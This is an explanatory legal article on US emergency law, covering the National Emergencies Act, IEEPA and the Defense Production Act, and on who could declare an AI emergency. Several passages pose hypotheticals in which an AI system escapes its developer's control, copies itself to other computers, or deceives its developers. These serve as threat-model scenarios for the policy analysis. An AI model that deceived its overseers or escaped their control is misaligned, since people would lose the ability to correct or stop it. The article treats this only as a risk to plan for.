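# US presidential emergency powers and the declaration of an AI emergency

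## Who can declare an AI emergency in the United States today

In the United States, only the president can declare a national emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that artificial intelligence (AI) "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action". He wanted Congress to pause work on the most advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Gioino reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) that no vote followed and the speech changed no law.

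The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA), which sets the procedure for declaring, renewing and ending national emergencies, authorizes only "the President" to declare one. Neither Senator Sanders nor the full Senate, by voting to agree with him, could have done so under the Act. *Declaration of national emergency by President*, a page in Counsel Stack's legal database, contains the text of the provision and many of the proclamations that presidents have issued under it.

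Still, Sanders aimed his speech at Congress, which can pass a law on AI without an emergency. His bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and he plans to bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Emergency powers matter most when Congress has passed little on a subject, because the president must then rely on older laws. That is close to the current situation with AI. The outgoing Republican-led Congress declined to pass legislation restricting the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

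No US statute defines an AI emergency. Informally, it is a situation involving AI that an official finds grave and urgent enough to justify powers not available in ordinary times. The practical effect depends almost entirely on which official makes that judgment and which powers follow from it.

### How emergency law works

Most American emergency powers come from statutes that Congress passed well before the emergency in question. These statutes give the president standby powers, which the president can use only after stating that certain conditions hold. According to Rennack and Elsea's Congressional Research Service study, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to regulate transactions with wartime enemies, then widened it in the 1930s so that a president could declare an emergency in peacetime and take sweeping powers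 over domestic as well as international transactions. Congress later passed more such laws. The Brennan Center, a progressive law and policy organization, has counted 150 emergency powers, most of which presidents have never used, according to NPR's *President Trump is testing the limits of emergency powers again* (2025).

To use a standby power, the president makes a finding, which is a formal statement that the conditions in the statute hold. In the COVID-19 proclamation of 13 March 2020, for example, President Donald Trump wrote that 1,645 people in 47 states had caught the virus as of the day before, that its spread threatened to strain the health system, and that the outbreak therefore constituted a national emergency. There is no obvious equivalent of that case count for AI.

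An emergency declaration makes particular powers available to the president and leaves the rest of the law unchanged. Trump's COVID-19 proclamation allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to waive certain requirements of Medicare, Medicaid, children's health insurance and the health-privacy rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush listed the sections of military and Coast Guard law that he meant to use. Trump's January 2025 proclamation on the southern border invoked two provisions, one for calling up reservists and one for military construction. A president who declared an AI emergency today could likewise use only powers that Congress had already written, mostly to deal with wars, epidemics and hostile foreign governments.

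Congress or a court may then respond. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by a law of 10 April 2023, a little over three years after it began, though a president can veto such a law. People harmed by an order can sue. Judges have been more willing to question whether a statute grants the power the president used than whether there was a real emergency. In *V.O.S. Selections v. Trump* (2025), the Court of International Trade held that Trump's tariffs went beyond what the emergency statute he used authorizes. But when Trump talked of ordering US companies to return from abroad, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted that federal judges would be "extremely reluctant" to second-guess his view of the danger.

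### Saying, declaring and finding

People use the word "declare" for three acts that have very different effects in law.

Anyone can say that there is an emergency, as Sanders did on 2 December, but saying so triggers no emergency powers. The same would be true if a president called AI an emergency at a press conference but signed nothing.

To declare a national emergency under the NEA, the president must issue a proclamation, send it to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president can use powers that Congress has reserved for national emergencies only after he "specifically declares" one.

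A finding under a particular statute is a separate act and often requires no emergency declaration. On 11 June 2026 Trump wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. That wording matches section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which requires such a finding before the government can sponsor agreements among companies. Trump did not have to declare a national emergency first. He invoked the same act on 22 October, again by memorandum, to expand petroleum capacity "essential to national defense", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

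Some powers require both acts. In May 2020 Trump declared an emergency over foreign-made equipment in the electricity grid, and in the same order he determined that the unrestricted supply of that equipment was an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that came at least substantially from abroad. He could not have used the statute he relied on without that determination. The line between the two acts can be hard to draw even for government lawyers. In 2016 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel produced two opinions on emergency statutes that do not expressly require a declaration. A reader told that a president has "declared an AI emergency" therefore needs to check what the president signed and which statutes it cites.

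### The three statutes that matter most

The National Emergencies Act (NEA) sets procedures for national emergencies, but by itself it gives the president no power over AI companies, because the powers that a declaration makes available come from other statutes.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States.

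The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president steer private industry for national defense, for example by making a company fill a government order before its other orders. The president can use its main powers without a declared emergency.

Analysts have long recognized that the 1977 and 1950 acts might apply to AI, though neither was written for it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, lists both among the tools the White House could use to address AI. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, stresses that the DPA covers more than military equipment and that its application to AI "can be substantial". In 2023, President Joe Biden used the DPA to require developers of especially large models to tell the government about their training and safety tests, as Bloomberg Law described in *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold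 War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). Grabow (2026) is more critical, arguing in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of "national defense" and turned a wartime mobilization law into a general-purpose economic tool.

### What people have in mind

Four kinds of event come up when people talk about an AI emergency, and they fit the statutes unequally well.

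Sanders worries most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. He told the Senate there was "a real possibility that AI could escape human control" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). He said that he was not an expert and relied on people who are. His prepared remarks cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of human extinction (Curi, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, 2026). If an American company built the system and was running it in an American data center, the threat might have no foreign source, and IEEPA would be a poor fit.

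A sudden jump in AI capability would be a stranger emergency because it could happen before anything had gone wrong. A company might train a model far stronger than any before it, perhaps by having AI systems improve their own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Giella noted that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of this process if it is "fully unconstrained". A president who acted at this stage would be acting on a forecast. Trump had infection counts in March 2020, but here he would have to rely on test results and the opinions of experts, who might well disagree.

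A trained AI model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. If a foreign government stole the weights, the foreign threat that IEEPA requires would be clear enough. But thieves can copy the file many times, and a presidential order could not bring the copies back.

Another possible emergency is an attack that people carry out with AI's help, for example against banks or power stations. In November 2026, outages disrupted banking, air travel, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Sanders said these incidents might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns in the country's infrastructure. Trump said he was not worried, and his administration insisted that the outages were not linked, as Giella reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats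 take Congress* (2026). Of the two men, only Trump could have declared an emergency, and he saw no need to.

### No other certifier

For other dangers, Congress has sometimes given an official besides the president a role in declaring an emergency. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can declare a public health emergency, and did so over COVID-19 on 31 January 2020, six weeks before Trump proclaimed a national emergency. The waivers that Trump authorized could last only as long as the secretary's emergency did. The secretary was therefore a certifier, meaning a person or body whose finding has legal effect.

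No federal statute on AI designates anyone to declare an AI emergency. No agency head can trigger emergency powers by certifying that a model has escaped control or that its capabilities have passed a dangerous threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, which safety advocates want the new Congress to take up, were still proposals in November 2026.

No president had declared a national emergency about AI as such by 5 December 2026. Presidents have declared emergencies on related subjects. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), dated 26 August, concerns the electricity grid that data centers depend on, rather than AI itself. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, as Compton described in *Trump signs executive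 order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), so a search for "AI" might miss a future declaration.

This leaves a legal question and a political one. The legal question is which orders a president could give to an AI company, a data center or a foreign buyer under existing statutes, after making the required findings, and which would need a new act of Congress. The answer depends on the wording of each statute and on what courts have let presidents do with it.

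The political question is whether one person should be allowed to make the finding. One worry is that a president may fail to recognize a real emergency. Trump was playing down the need for new AI guardrails in September 2026 even as some of the technology's most prominent leaders asked for more oversight, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). The opposite worry is that a president may declare emergencies too readily. Steil, in *What is an "International Emergency," and Who Gets to Decide?*, points to the massive growth in ongoing IEEPA declarations and argues that the act has let presidents take dangerously excessive powers over the economy. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make state and federal officials use emergency powers routinely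 before any emergency occurs. A remedy for one of these failures can easily make the other worse. For example, requiring a second official's agreement would make reckless declarations harder, but it would also make it harder to declare a real emergency in the middle of the night.

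## The National Emergencies Act: declaring, renewing and ending an emergency

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after discovering that it had lost track of which emergencies were still in effect. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying the effects of ending the emergency that President Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee found three more still in effect, the oldest dating from 1933. They concerned a banking crisis, a postal strike, and currency and foreign trade.

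The Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 14 September 1976, ended the four emergencies then in effect and set rules for new ones. Nearly all of those rules concern paperwork and deadlines, and a president who wanted to declare an AI emergency could meet them within a few hours.

### What the president has to do

Section 1621 of the Act, in title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets the president declare a national emergency to use any law that grants "special or extraordinary power" during one. The Act does not define a national emergency. The Senate amended the bill to make clear that it gave presidents no new authority to declare emergencies, but did not add a test for what counts as one. Presidents have often declared emergencies by executive order rather than proclamation. Either way, they must notify Congress and publish the declaration.

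Section 1631, the most demanding part of the Act, requires the president to name the statute that grants an emergency power before using it. He can name additional statutes in later executive orders. President George W. Bush declared an emergency on 14 September 2001 and expanded it that same day, in November 2001 and in December 2003. President Donald Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and was still building on it fifteen months later, when he issued five determinations under the Defense Production Act in a single day. A president could similarly expand an AI emergency declaration that looked modest when it was signed.

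Section 1641 requires the president to keep an index of significant orders and to send the orders to Congress promptly, and confidentially where appropriate. In an AI emergency, confidentiality could keep much of this information from the public. The president must also report what the government has spent under the emergency within 90 days after the end of each six-month period. The report covers only federal spending, so it would leave out any costs that an order imposed on AI companies.

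Under section 1622, an emergency lapses on its first anniversary unless the president renews it. To do so he publishes a notice in the 90 days before the anniversary and sends it to Congress. The president can renew an emergency any number of times without Congress's approval.

### What a declaration opens

A declaration lets the president use emergency powers granted in other statutes, but orders nothing by itself. Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* counts 137 of these provisions, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture, including powers to shut down or take over communications facilities. Goitein works at the Brennan Center, which keeps the standard count. The 2019 edition of the center's guide lists another 13 powers that are available only if Congress declares the emergency, which probably explains why news reports often give a total of 150.

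Some of the 137 powers have further conditions. IEEPA, for example, requires a foreign threat. But nearly 100 have no meaningful condition apart from the declaration, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026). One of these is a waiver in the DPA, which Trump invoked using his energy emergency, that lifts the usual limits on how the president directs investment in domestic industry. Diamond argues that there is then "arguably no law left for a court to apply", because the waiver removes every standard a judge could use to review the decision.

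Declaring a national emergency gives the president only the powers on this list, though the list is long and parts of it are very loose. Trump has sometimes talked as if there were no such limit. Asked in 2025 about sending troops to Chicago, he claimed "the right to do anything I want to do" if he thought the country was in danger. That year he also threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, D.C., after a 30-day legal limit ran out. Goitein points out that none of the 137 provisions gives the president any authority over that police force, so the declaration would not have helped him.

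The same check applies to AI. If a president declares an emergency and then orders a company to delete a model, the company's lawyers will ask which of the named statutes authorizes the order. If none does, the declaration gives the order no additional legal authority.

### About fifty emergencies at once

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, two months before Trump declared his latest emergency over the power grid. About 50 were still in force, and the Cato Institute has also counted 50. The oldest of these is the emergency over Iran that President Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979 and Trump renewed in November 2025.

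The Brennan Center's list marks only seven of the 91 emergencies as not involving IEEPA, which leaves 84, or 92 percent. The true share is a little lower, because the list omits that mark from the southern border proclamation of January 2025, which cites only the NEA and military law. Trump later widened that emergency with tariff orders under IEEPA. Of the emergencies still in force, the list marks three as not involving IEEPA: those concerning ships near Cuba, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russian ships in American ports.

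Most standing emergencies are sanctions programs. They freeze the assets of foreign officials, armed groups or drug traffickers, and few Americans notice them. A declaration about an American company's AI system, running in an American data center, would be a much rarer kind. Before 2019, Goitein notes, presidents declared emergencies outside IEEPA only for sudden events such as the 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina.

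The number of emergencies in effect has still grown since 1976. Gene Healy of the Cato Institute told a Senate committee that its predecessor had been appalled to find four in effect, and that there were 43 by the time he testified. Healy also said that presidents had apparently never used nearly 70 percent of the standby powers. He credited luck and self-restraint, since very little in the law would have stopped them.

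### How Congress lost the power to end an emergency alone

The 1976 Act let Congress end an emergency by passing a concurrent resolution with a majority in each chamber. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president, so he could not veto it.

In *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 deportation case, the Supreme Court struck down devices of this kind, known as legislative vetoes. The Court reasoned that Congress must overturn an executive action the same way it makes any law, by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. The ruling affected dozens of statutes. In 1985 Congress amended the NEA to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which a president can veto.

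Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, played down its importance. He argued that if both chambers wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed, they would reach "the same point of impasse" with either kind of resolution. That was true once *Chadha* had left concurrent resolutions without legal force, but Congress was still in a much weaker position than the 1976 act had intended. A president who had once needed a majority in at least one chamber to keep an emergency going now needed only a little over a third of one chamber.

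The Act's fast track to a vote survived. A committee has 15 days to report a termination resolution, and the full chamber then has three days to vote on it. The same deadlines then apply in the other chamber. If both chambers pass the same text, they could therefore finish within 36 days, and a Senate minority could not block the vote by filibuster. An attempt to override a veto follows the ordinary rules instead of the fast track.

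Each chamber can also switch the fast track off, because the Constitution lets it set its own rules. In June 2021 the Democratic-led House switched it off for a Republican resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. Representative Paul Gosar introduced an identical resolution two days later, so the House passed a second rule that covered all such resolutions. Republican leaders blocked votes on Trump's tariff emergencies in March 2025, as Monicken reported. They tried again in February 2026 with a rule that would have prevented votes until August, but three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat it, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026).

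The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether to end an emergency. One sponsor told the House in 1975 that Congress was "deliberately forcing" itself to face the question, but the requirement didn't have that effect. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held two reviews of the Iran emergency in 1980, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another discussion of ending an emergency until 2005. Congress has come to treat the six-month review as an optional chance to vote.

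### The arithmetic of a veto

Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators.

The clearest test came in 2019. Congress had given Trump less money than he requested for a wall on the southern border, so on 15 February he declared an emergency to get the rest from military construction funds. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41 even though Trump's party controlled it. He vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the 286 needed for a two-thirds majority.

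Congress tried again six months later, as the Act allows. Both chambers passed a second resolution, and Trump vetoed it. This time the Senate voted first on the override, and the 53 to 36 vote was seven short of the two-thirds needed. Majorities voted against Trump in all six recorded votes on the two resolutions, including the override attempts, but the emergency remained in effect.

| Emergency and vote | For–against | Two-thirds of those voting | Margin |
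|---|---|---|---|
| Border, House override, March 2019 | 248–181 | 286 | 38 short |
| Border, Senate override, October 2019 | 53–36 | 60 | 7 short |
| COVID-19, House passage, February 2023 | 229–197 | 284 | 55 short |
| COVID-19, Senate passage, March 2023 | 68–23 | 61 | 7 over |
| Canada tariffs, Senate passage, April 2025 | 51–48 | 66 | 15 short |
| Canada tariffs, House passage, February 2026 | 219–211 | 287 | 68 short |

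The COVID-19 resolution is the only one of the 16 introduced by February 2025 that became law. It had less support in the House than the border resolution, but President Joe Biden signed it. He had opposed ending the emergency that way, and had renewed it on 10 February 2023, nine days after the House voted to end it. If he had vetoed the resolution, the House would have needed 55 more votes than the resolution had received to override him. Because Congress ended the emergency with the president's consent, the case is a much weaker precedent than it first appears.

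The tariff votes fit the same pattern. The Senate voted in April 2025 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, and the House passed its own resolution on 11 February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) predicted a veto if the Senate agreed. That same month the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs, ruling that Trump had exceeded his statutory authority. The Brennan Center's June list does not record the emergency as ended. A lawsuit over the statute may likewise stop an AI order sooner than a vote to end the emergency.

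The president can also end an emergency by proclamation at any time, and so can a successor. Trump renewed the border emergency on 15 January 2021, five days before leaving office, and Biden ended it on his first day in office. Trump revoked Biden's proclamation and declared a new border emergency on the first day of his second term.

### A one-page AI declaration

Suppose that an AI system escapes its developer's control and that the president signs the following on 1 March 2027:

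> An artificial intelligence system is operating outside the control of the company that built it and copying itself to other computers. I therefore declare, under the National Emergencies Act, that a national emergency has existed since February 26, 2027. I intend to use section 12302 of title 10 of the United States Code and the emergency waiver in section 303 of the Defense Production Act. I am sending this proclamation to Congress and the Federal Register today.

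These four sentences would be enough. Bush's proclamation of September 2001, which Counsel Stack reproduces, is hardly longer. It describes the emergency in one sentence and lists the statutes in another, and the rest is formalities. Bush dated his emergency from three days before he signed, as this example does.

The president could leave out the third sentence and name the statutes in a later order, but he could not use any emergency powers until he did. As drafted, the declaration would let the military call up reservists and let the president direct money into industry without the usual limits. It would not let him order the company to shut the system down or make a cloud provider cut off its customers. To do either, he would need authority from another statute, because the NEA does not provide it.

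To declare an emergency under the NEA, the president does not have to name the AI system or the company, attach test results, or show that anyone has been hurt. No scientist or agency head has to agree with him. He needs a foreign connection only if he wants to use IEEPA. The infection figures in Trump's COVID-19 proclamation made it more persuasive, but the NEA did not require them.

The president's claim does not have to be true. If the system turned out to have been under control all along, the declaration would probably stand until somebody ended it, because courts often treat a direct challenge to a declaration as a political question that judges should not decide. A president could also replace the first sentence with "Artificial intelligence is advancing faster than the government can respond", and the declaration would have the same status under the NEA.

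Each chamber would be due to consider a vote by 1 September 2027. The first spending report could arrive as late as the end of November. The president could publish a renewal notice from early December, and without one the emergency would lapse on 1 March 2028.

The notice could be very short. When Biden renewed the 2001 emergency in 2024, his stated reason was that the terrorist threat continued. Trump extended his energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation, according to Diamond. A president could similarly write each year that the threat from AI continues, and that would be hard to disprove. Presidents of both parties renewed the 2001 emergency every year through 2025. An AI emergency could last as long and pass to presidents who had no part in declaring it.

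Ending the emergency would not undo everything done under it. According to the Act's text on govinfo, the government's publications site, the powers stop on the termination date, but penalties already incurred, rights already matured and proceedings still under way remain. A company fined in the first month, for example, would still owe the money.

### Two readings of the missing definition

On a generous reading, Congress left "national emergency" undefined because nobody can list future crises in advance. Canaparo and Larkin (2023), in *The Constitution and Emergencies*, defend the omission, though they severely criticize how presidents have used these powers. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, they argue that any workable definition would have to be broad enough to cover something like the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which no drafter would have foreseen. They add that judges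 would then have to apply vague words during a crisis, with poor information, and would defer to the president anyway. They would instead give presidents fewer emergency powers, for a shorter time.

AI strengthens this argument in one respect. A definition of emergency written in 1976 would almost certainly have mentioned war, invasion, disaster and perhaps economic collapse. An AI system that copies itself from one data center to another might have fallen outside all of these, and government lawyers would have lost time early in the crisis arguing about whether it was an attack.

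The less generous reading is that the word "emergency", left undefined, sets no limit at all. Goitein stresses that the Act gives the president broad discretion and that, until recently, presidents were restrained mostly by custom. She cites Trump's 2019 remark about the border wall: "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." Trump came close to admitting that there was no emergency in the ordinary sense of the word, but the declaration stayed in force until Biden ended it.

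As a description of the law as it stands, the second reading is the more accurate.

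## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act: foreign threats and foreign property

Most national emergencies rely on IEEPA for their practical force. The act lets a president freeze a company's money, cancel its contracts and forbid Americans to do business with it, without first asking Congress or a judge. Those powers would be very useful in an AI emergency, but the act requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. Both conditions would be hard to meet if the danger came from an American company's own model.

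### The threat and the property

*50 USC 1701* requires the source of the threat to lie "in whole or substantial part outside the United States" and the president to declare a national emergency over that particular threat. The powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose", so a president who declared an emergency over Chinese theft of model weights could not lawfully use them to close an American lab over an unrelated dispute.

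The words "substantial part" are broad, because a threat can be partly domestic and Congress did not specify how large the foreign share must be. On this point, the president need only report to Congress why he believes the threat comes from abroad. He must also consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", but in a fast-moving crisis he could easily conclude that consultation was impossible.

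The condition about property comes from section 1702 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*, which covers dealings in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Americans can be required to obey orders under this section. For example, the Treasury can freeze a foreign lab's bank account by ordering the American bank that holds it to block the account. Section 1702 also covers foreign exchange, bank payments that involve a foreign interest, and the movement of currency or securities across the border.

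Courts rarely question the declaration of an emergency, but they do review the orders that follow. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania confirmed that this review extends to orders under IEEPA. The government may show the judge classified evidence in private, so a company could lose its case on evidence it never saw.

### What the president can order

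Section 1702 lets the president investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit almost anything a person might do with property, including buying, holding, using and exporting it. The table gives examples of how these powers could apply to AI if the president had met both conditions.

| Power | Chips | Cloud computing | Weights | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
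| Investigate | Demand a dealer's records of foreign sales | Demand a list of foreign customers renting large clusters | Demand logs of a suspected transfer abroad | Demand the names of a fund's foreign backers |
| Block | Freeze a foreign buyer's order in the warehouse | Lock a foreign customer out of its account | Bar all use of a foreign lab's copy on American servers | Freeze a foreign investor's shares and dividends |
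| Regulate | Require a license for each foreign sale | Require identity checks on foreign customers | Set security terms for sharing weights with a foreign partner | Allow a foreign stake only without a board seat |
| Direct or compel | Make a dealer take back chips leased to a foreign firm | Make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run | Make a lab cut off a foreign partner | Make a lab withhold technical data from a foreign shareholder |
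| Prohibit | Ban sales to a named country | Ban rentals to a named lab | Ban transfers to a named country | Ban new foreign stakes |

"Nullify" and "void" let the president cancel deals that the parties have already signed.

The power to investigate might matter most in the first days of an emergency. The president can require any person to supply complete information under oath about a transaction that IEEPA covers, before, during or after it takes place. He could use this power to find out which foreign customers had been running a dangerous model and whose computers they had used.

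When the president blocks a server, its owner keeps legal title but cannot use, sell or move the server. The president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack on the United States, whether by a government or by individuals. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to confiscate Iraqi government funds in American accounts. Without armed hostilities or an attack, a president could freeze a Chinese lab's servers in Virginia but could not give them to the Pentagon. Government lawyers might argue that a serious foreign cyberattack counts as an attack.

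Complying with an order under the Act discharges a company's other obligations to the extent of the order. A cloud provider that cut off a foreign customer under such an order would therefore have a defense if the customer sued for breach of contract. This removes one of the main reasons a provider might stall.

### Speed and penalties

A blocking order can take effect on the day the president signs it. Presidents usually give no advance notice, arguing that the owner could otherwise move the money out of reach in seconds. Since 2001 the government has also been able to block property during an investigation.

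Presidents sometimes act more slowly. On 6 August 2020, President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list which dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, would be forbidden. The department published the list 43 days later. It gave app stores nine more days to drop TikTok, and internet companies until 12 November to stop supporting it. Those delays gave TikTok and its users time to go to court before any of the bans took effect.

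Anyone who breaks an order faces a civil penalty of up to $250,000, which the Treasury raises for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A cloud provider that rented $30 million of computing to a blocked lab could owe $60 million, even if it had not meant to break the law. A willful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The largest AI companies could probably absorb the fines, but their executives would take the risk of prison seriously.

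### The exemption for information

IEEPA bars the president from regulating or prohibiting four things "directly or indirectly": personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, ordinary travel, and "information or informational materials" that cross the border.

The exemption for information matters most for AI. Congress added it in 1988 through the Berman Amendment, after the government had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries and restricted how Americans could pay for material from Cuba. The Treasury interpreted the exemption narrowly, leaving out telecommunications, and Congress responded in 1994 by protecting information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The exemption's non-exhaustive list of examples includes films, posters, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

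The president can still control some exports of information, including those that violate espionage law. The exemption also does not cover material controlled under two older export provisions, but Congress repealed both in 2018. It is unclear whether today's export controls take their place, and the answer could matter a great deal for AI model weights.

### TikTok and WeChat in court

The TikTok bans gave judges their first real chance to apply the exemption to a very large online service. The Commerce Department had barred American companies from distributing or hosting the app, speeding up its delivery, carrying its traffic or using its code in other software. The government argued that it was regulating only deals between businesses, and that any effect on users' videos was incidental.

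In *Marland*, three people who made a living from TikTok videos sued in Pennsylvania. Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the bans because they would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with some 600 million users abroad. She held that the purpose of the bans did not matter, because Congress had added the word "indirectly" to stop the government from excusing such effects as incidental. The government warned that she was creating an "IEEPA-free zone", and she replied that Congress had already created one.

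The plaintiffs also argued that Trump needed a new declaration because the 2019 emergency he relied on named neither TikTok nor China. Judge Beetlestone did not decide that point, since she had already ruled for them on the exemption.

In Washington, Judge Carl Nichols reached the same result by a different test. He reasoned in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) that the government regulates something "indirectly" only when it aims to. He found two aims in the government's own documents: keeping Americans' data from China and keeping Chinese propaganda from Americans. Both involved information, since the data consisted of "text, images, video, and audio". He suggested that the government might be able to shut down *The New York Times* for smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers, but could not shut it down to stop the news, even by cutting off its ink and web hosting.

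He also ruled that the bans probably interfered with personal communications. The government had argued that these communications were valuable to TikTok, but he pointed out that telephone calls are valuable to telephone companies and Congress had still protected them. The exemption depends on whether the people communicating transfer something of value to each other. That reasoning would help a paid chatbot less, because the user pays the company at the other end of the conversation.

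The difference between the two tests could decide an AI case. Suppose a president cut off a foreign chatbot because its operator was using it to break into American computers. The order might well survive Judge Nichols's test, since its aim would have nothing to do with the chatbot's answers. It would be vulnerable under Judge Beetlestone's test if millions of Americans could no longer receive those answers.

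The suit over Trump's parallel order against WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, developed very differently from the TikTok suit (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2020). WeChat's users won their injunction on constitutional grounds, and Goldman (2020), in *Court Again Enjoins Anti-TikTok Executive Order*, treats that outcome as obvious. An AI order that got past IEEPA's exemption could therefore still violate the First Amendment.

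These cases are useful guides but weak precedents. They were preliminary rulings by trial judges, and President Joe Biden withdrew the orders in 2021 before an appeals court had ruled on either TikTok injunction. In 2024, Congress passed a separate law to force TikTok's sale rather than rely on IEEPA.

### Would published weights be exempt?

Some labs publish their models' weights for anyone to download. No court has decided whether the exemption covers these weights, and there are serious arguments on both sides.

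A file of weights is information in the obvious sense that it consists of numbers, and Congress protected information in any format. Everyone who downloads a published model gets the same file, just as everyone who buys a film gets the same film. The Biden administration's January 2025 export controls on weights excluded published weights, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. That rule rested on export law, so it doesn't settle how IEEPA applies to weights, but it shows that even officials who wanted to control weights exempted published ones.

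The argument against applying the exemption to model weights is that people can use them to perform tasks, such as writing a computer virus, that a film cannot. The closest precedent is *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), in which the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the conviction of an engineer who sold chemical-industry software called ChemPlan to Iranian buyers. ChemPlan let users enter their own data and generate customized reports, which makes it more like a language model than a poster. The court accepted a Treasury rule that the exemption does not protect material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal.

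I would not be surprised by a different result for published weights. 

The appeals court distinguished custom-made material from mass-produced material, and ChemPlan's seller tailored it to each buyer. Finished weights that a lab posts online count as mass-produced under that distinction. The court also deferred to the Treasury's interpretation under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Judge Nichols thought the Treasury's rule went too far in 2020, when that doctrine still applied.

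The exemption is probably best read to cover a finished, published file but not paid work to adapt the model for a particular foreign buyer. A judge might be less sure that the file is covered after seeing classified evidence that terrorists were using it.

### A Chinese model served to Americans

In July 2026 the Trump administration threatened to sanction Chinese AI labs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Lawfare reported that Moonshot was about to release the weights of its new model, Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the Chinese firms that "we have the ability to sanction them", according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he also raised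 the possibility of putting them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, replied that the threats lacked evidence and legal backing.

Bessent had the stronger legal argument. A Chinese lab might rent servers from an American cloud provider and sell chatbot subscriptions to Americans. The alleged threat would come from China, and the lab would have an interest in its cloud account, contracts, weights and subscribers' payments. The Treasury could block all of these at once. The cloud provider would have to lock the servers, and an American who renewed a subscription would be breaking the law.

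The exemption for information would be the lab's best defense, so the government's stated reasons would matter. If officials complained about propaganda in the chatbot's answers, they would repeat the mistake they made with TikTok. An order based on theft would be stronger, because Congress amended IEEPA in 2014 to allow sanctions for economic espionage in cyberspace. Judge Nichols accepted that stopping such espionage is a legitimate aim, though he found that the amendment created no exception to the exemption. The lab could also deny that distillation is espionage, since it can be done just by asking a rival's chatbot many questions.

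Published weights would be much harder to control. Once Americans had downloaded the model, the lab's interest in their copies might be little more than its copyright and license terms. A president could stop Americans from paying the lab for support or hosting, but that would not remove the copies.

### An American model served to Americans

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas, runs it there and sells it mainly to Americans. Tests suggest that the model is deceiving its developers and could soon escape their control, so the president wants to shut it down under IEEPA.

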